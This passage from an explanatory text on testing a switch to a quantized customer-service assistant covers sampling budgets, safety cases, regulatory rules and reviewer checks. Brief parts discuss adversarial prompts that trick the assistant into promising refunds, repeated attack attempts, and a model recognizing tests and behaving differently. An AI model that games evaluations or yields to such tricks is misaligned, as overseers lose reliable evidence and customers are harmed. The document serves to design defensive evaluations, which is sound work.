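Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear gain, which was 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems, on a set of 164 programming problems. They had also chosen the warning sign after seeing the results. A tester can use predictions like these to decide what to run first, but shouldn't use them to decide which inputs count towards the estimated failure rate, because the sample would no longer be random.

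### Dividing a budget

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers customers' questions and looks up their orders, and wants to switch it to a cheaper 4-bit version of the model. The current model invents an order detail in about 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the company wants to show that switching would add fewer than 10 such replies per 100,000. It can afford 600,000 replies, enough to run both models on 300,000 inputs.

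| Source | Inputs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recent logged conversations, drawn at random | 235,000 | Estimate the overall change in the failure rate |
| Extra logged conversations from six rare classes | 30,000 | Check long sessions, less common languages and other risky uses |
| Logged conversations altered by a generator | 20,000 | Combine real requests with missing orders and tool errors |
| Generated conversations | 13,000 | Try extreme values, such as orders with thousands of items |
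| Conversations from business customers who volunteer them | 1,000 | Cover accounts that the company doesn't log |
| 200 hand-written cases, five runs each | 1,000 | Recheck past failures and firm requirements |

None of the budget goes to public collections because the company has better data of its own. A gradual release doesn't need a share either, since the company has to answer those customers anyway.

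Only the random sample can support the claim about the overall rate. Suppose the old model invents a detail in 24 of the 235,000 replies and the new one in 30. The difference is 2.6 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3.1. The upper limit of the 90% interval is 7.7 per 100,000, so the new model passes. With a tenth of the budget, the company would have to accept a margin of around 30 per 100,000 for a similar chance of passing.

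The company uses the other samples for narrower questions. It tests 5,000 inputs from each rare class, so a run with no failures puts an upper bound of 0.06% on that class's failure rate. If the altered or generated conversations expose a fault, the company can search its logs for the conditions that trigger it and estimate how often customers will encounter it.

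## Writing the safety case for a model change

The company that wants a cheaper 4-bit assistant has good evidence that the switch would add fewer than 10 invented order details per 100,000 replies. It still doesn't know whether the new model is easier to trick, whether it handles long conversations well, or whether the software that runs it is correct. A *safety case* combines the answers into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

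### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose the company's existing safety case includes the *claim* that the assistant never shows one customer another customer's order. The *evidence* is a set of tests in which the program that fetches orders refused every request for an order that didn't belong to the logged-in customer. The *argument* is that these tests support the claim because the assistant can reach orders only through that program, so even a badly behaved model can't obtain another customer's order. A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail even if the evidence is accurate. For example, someone may have given the assistant a search tool that bypasses the program.

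A *change case* reuses the old safety case by arguing that the new model is equivalent to the old one, or no worse, in the respects that matter. The company checks which of the old claims the change could affect. The claim about other customers' orders carries over, because it doesn't depend on the model. A filter that blocks unsuitable replies needs new tests even if its code hasn't changed, because its developers tuned it to the old model's wording.

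Equivalence is useful only if the old case was strong enough. Suppose the company will accept at most 30 invented details per 100,000 replies, and the old case showed that the old model's rate was at most 15. If the new model adds fewer than 10, its rate is below 25, which is acceptable. In general, the company needs

old upper bound + margin ≤ acceptable limit

A second change with the same margin could raise the rate to 35, even though each model was equivalent to the one before it. The company can prevent this drift by comparing every new version with the original as well as with the version before it.

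### What the rules require of a changed model

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. It covers large-scale risks, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model, so a model that invents order details could satisfy it.

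The Code allows a developer to do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The reference must have completed a full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies, for a particular risk, on three conditions:

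1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in the safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

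The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error. A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outsiders, and if it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer doesn't have to update its report every six months.

A 4-bit version of an assessed model would probably meet the benchmark condition easily, because quantization tends to leave capability scores unchanged or lower them. The third condition matters more. If quantization also made the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, its scores could fall while the risk rose. A developer that never compared the two models' refusals could truthfully report that it knew of no difference. The Code also gives no number for "negligible", the same omission that Singh found in published claims about compressed models.

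The Code requires *external validity*, meaning that test results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, but it doesn't specify where test inputs must come from. It also requires tests to match the software and tools people will use with the model. The developer's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A type of prompt that makes up 10% of an evaluation has a 59% chance of not appearing in five samples, but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

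The report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold, in effect a list of defeaters. If a deliberate change materially undermines the justification, the developer must complete a new full assessment before releasing the changed model.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) is less specific. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and publish a framework explaining how they decide that a modification is substantial. Developers therefore largely decide for themselves whether quantization counts. The law has no rule about test inputs, and an analysis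 for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an unsupported claim that a modified model is no more dangerous than the original could have legal consequences.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's response to both sets of rules. OpenAI will update its report if, for example, further training materially changes a model's capabilities. It uses the Code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models and may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The framework doesn't define a substantial modification or specify a source of test inputs. OpenAI has developed a method for replaying real conversations, but the framework doesn't commit the company to using it.

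Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same California law. It has also proposed a federal rule under which developers would update a model's published documentation after substantially modifying the model. Its outline of that rule doesn't define "substantially" or mention test inputs.

Medical regulation is more demanding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get permission in advance for future changes to AI-enabled devices through a *predetermined change control plan*. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, how they will make and test them, and the benefits and risks. The current version, issued in August 2025, has the same three parts.

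One of the 2024 examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The manufacturer has to show that false alarms fall significantly and that the share of real emergencies detected stays within a preset margin of the original device's. The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version before it, to protect against drift. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it shouldn't make the change.

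The guidance comes closest to specifying where inputs should come from. Test data should represent the device's intended patients and settings, and the manufacturer must keep them separate from the training data. The FDA also asks which challenging cases the manufacturer will test, and whether it will rerun past patients' data through the new version. These are recommendations, so manufacturers can propose another approach. The recommendations are also easier to follow for an intensive-care monitor, whose patients are a fairly well-defined group, than for a model that people use for almost anything.

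### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case written once, before release, can become wrong without anyone noticing, so researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere have looked for ways to keep safety cases up to date. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model isn't good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. It divides this claim into narrower ones, each supported by particular tests. If a new version does better on one test, the developer can trace which claims depend on that test.

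*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) includes updates to the risk estimate in its argument. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get round a model's safeguards, and a mathematical model converts this into an estimate of risk. The developer keeps revising the risk estimate after release, so it can respond if attackers find an easier method.

Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose software that partly automates the updates. They borrow the *safety performance indicator* from self-driving cars. This is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold that shows when the claim may no longer hold. They demonstrated the system on the hacking template, which shows how it would work but not that it catches faults in practice. They also stress that the initial argument still has to be right.

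An indicator for a rare failure can be slow to show an increase. Suppose the company has staff check every reply that its grader flags among 35,000 random replies a week. At the old rate of 10 per 100,000, they would find an average of 3.5 invented details a week. An alarm set to go off at nine or more a week would do so by chance about once every two years. If the rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about 27% of weeks, so the company would wait nearly four weeks on average for it. For a catastrophe that should never happen, the count could stay at zero until one happens.

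Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Updating the safety case more often wouldn't remove this bias. Leveson thought people should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people, supports this criticism. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had treated it largely as paperwork and assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. It concluded that the fire most likely started when fuel escaped during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The refuelling equipment had been added later, so the danger came from an interaction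 between a modification and an older part. A change case that relies on the old model's good record could fail in the same way.

### A change case for the 4-bit assistant

The company needs four new claims about the 4-bit model. For each claim, the table gives a source of inputs, a margin, a sample size and an observation that would defeat the claim even if the model passes the test.

| Claim about the 4-bit model | Inputs | Margin | Sample for each model | Defeating observation |
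|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rarely invents order details | Replayed conversations | Fewer than 10 more per 100,000 replies | 235,000 | The old model's rate in the replay is less than half, or more than double, its rate in real use |
| It is no easier to trick into promising refunds | Adversarial prompts, 20 tries each | Fewer than 2 percentage points more attacks succeed | 2,600 attacks | One attack works reliably on the new model and fails on the old one |
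| It doesn't mix up orders in long sessions | Recorded sessions, plus generated combinations | Fewer than 1 more failure per 1,000 recorded sessions, and no new repeatable failure in the generated ones | 22,000 recorded and 5,120 generated sessions | A real session fails because of a delay or tool error that the simulation can't reproduce |
| The new serving software calculates correctly | Recorded arrays and extreme values | Rounding error only | A proof for each array shape, or 10,000 recorded arrays per shape | Production uses a shape that nobody checked |

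For ordinary behaviour, the company already has a result within the margin. Before relying on it, the company should compare the old model's failure rate in the replay, where it failed 24 times, with its known failure rate in real use. If the old model had failed only five times, the replay would be missing something that causes the failure, and might miss it for the new model too.

For misuse, the average success rate per try is a poor measure, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 tries on the old model and once in 100 on the new one. The difference is only 0.9 percentage points per try, but over 20 tries the chance of success rises from 2% to 18%. The company therefore counts the attacks that succeed at least once in 20 tries. The sample size is based on the assumptions that about 5% of attacks succeed this way on the old model and that the attacks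 are independent. If 2,600 prompts are variations on 26 tricks, they provide much less evidence than 2,600 independent attacks would.

A determined attacker can also try attacks that aren't on a fixed list. The company should give its testers the same amount of time with each model and let them adapt their attacks as they learn. Replayed traffic can supply ideas for attacks, but it can't show how well the model resists one that nobody has tried yet.

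For long sessions, the company replays recorded sessions with simulated tools and moves the clock forward wherever a customer paused. It chose a sample of 22,000 sessions by assuming that the old model mixes up orders in about 1 session in 1,000. The company had earlier planned for 5,000 per rare class, which is enough to reveal common faults but too few to detect a difference this small.

The generated sessions cover combinations of conditions that may be missing from the recordings. The company picks eight conditions that can be present or absent, such as a long pause, a tool error, a missing order or a change of language. It tries each of the 256 possible combinations in 20 different sessions. If a combination makes at least 14% of sessions fail, 20 sessions have at least a 95% chance of exposing it. The margin for these sessions is stricter because one repeatable failure is enough to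 identify a fault, even if nobody knows how often customers will meet it.

The company should test the serving software's new kernel against a slow, simple program that uses the same 4-bit numbers and does the arithmetic at high precision. A quantized model's results differ from the original's even if the kernel is perfect, so comparing the kernel with this program separates kernel mistakes from the loss caused by quantization, which the other tests measure.

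If a checker supports the kernel, the company can use it to prove that the kernel computes the same function as the simple program for every array shape used in production. The company still needs numerical tests for rounding and overflow. If the checker can't decide, the company can test 10,000 randomly chosen recorded arrays of one shape. If it finds no errors, it can bound the failure rate for that shape at 0.03% of calls. The company should also test the step that selects the next token at every batch size, since a correct kernel doesn't guarantee correct selection.

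The change goes ahead only if all four claims pass, so a model that is unacceptable in any of the three behavioural tests has at most a 5% chance of getting through. But a model exactly as good as the old one must also pass all three tests. If it had an 80% chance of passing each of the misuse and recorded-session tests, it would pass all three only about 61% of the time. The sample sizes in the table raise those two chances to 95%, and its chance of passing all three to about 87%, assuming the tests are independent.

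If one result is inconclusive, the company can narrow the claim to what the other results support. For example, it could use the 4-bit model for short conversations and keep the old model for long ones until it has collected more sessions.

### Whether rules should require natural inputs

A regulator that accepts any benchmark leaves a large gap in the evidence. Without natural inputs, a developer can't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The developer can also choose a mix of test prompts on which the new model does well, as in the homework service example. Replayed conversations look more realistic than synthetic prompts, which matters if the model might behave differently in a test.

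Privacy is one objection to a general requirement. Replaying conversations uses people's messages for a purpose they may not have expected. If the developer reports only totals to protect users' privacy, outsiders can't examine the inputs. The FDA's recommendations don't solve this problem, since patients' data are at least as sensitive as chat messages.

Natural inputs also provide little evidence about catastrophes, because even a large sample may not contain a single serious attempt to get help with a weapon. A rule that accepted only natural inputs would exclude the expert attacks that provide most of the useful evidence. Similarly, when a model first gains the ability to control a computer, there are no past conversations in which customers asked it to do so.

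A strict requirement would favour large developers too. A start-up with 500 conversations a day would need more than 15 months to collect 235,000, while a large chat service could do it in minutes. By then, the start-up's oldest conversations might no longer resemble current use. It could run a small release instead and make a weaker claim with a wider margin.

A better rule would require developers to name the source of inputs for each claim. Those with enough recent traffic would have to use natural inputs for any claim about how often something happens in ordinary use. For other claims, developers would explain why the synthetic inputs are suitable. A start-up could then release a low-risk product on limited evidence, provided it didn't claim to have shown that failures are rare. For high-risk uses, a developer with too little traffic should restrict the release, since a failure can do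 just as much harm when the developer is small.

### Questions for a reviewer

1. What did the old safety case prove, and does it still hold? Ask for the old model's measured failure rates as well as the differences between the models.

2. Which version is the reference? If it is only the latest one, ask for a comparison with the last version that had a full assessment.

3. Who chose the inputs for each claim, and what did they leave out? Ask for a list of discarded inputs, and choose your own random sample from those that remain.

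4. Did the developer fix the margins, sample sizes and grading rules before seeing any results? Ask for a dated copy of the plan and an explanation of every later change.

5. Can the tests detect a bad model? Running the old model against itself should show no difference, and a deliberately damaged version should fail.

6. How many results were inconclusive? Count failed runs, unsupported kernels and disputed grades as missing evidence, and check whether the final claim excludes the inputs they came from.

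7. Could the model recognize the tests? Ask how often it did so in each set of inputs, and how often it shows the same suspicion in real use.

8. Who tried to prove the case wrong? Leveson's criticism has less force if someone independent had the time, access and authority to look for defeaters, and if the developer publishes what that person found.

### When to reopen the case

The EU's Code lists several grounds for revisiting a justification, including changes in a model's tools or use, serious incidents, near misses, and new doubts about the tests. For the 4-bit assistant, the company could agree on these events in advance:

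| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new chip, compiler, kernel or batch size | Serving software, then a sample of replayed conversations |
| A change to the standing instructions or the reply filter | Ordinary behaviour and misuse |
| A new tool, or permission to change orders | Misuse and long sessions, with new generated combinations |
| A new market or language, or a marked change in what customers ask | Ordinary behaviour, with recent conversations |
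| A newly published way of tricking similar models | Misuse |
| A serious incident, a near miss or an alarm from an indicator | The claim it contradicts, and the tests that missed it |
| A fault in the grader or simulator | Every claim that relies on it |
| Evidence that the old model was unsafe | The whole case |

In the last case, equivalence no longer supports the safety case, because the new model may share the old one's fault. Under the Code, a developer whose reference model loses its status has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. If customers are already being harmed, the company should restrict or withdraw the assistant before doing either, since going back to the old model wouldn't fix the fault.
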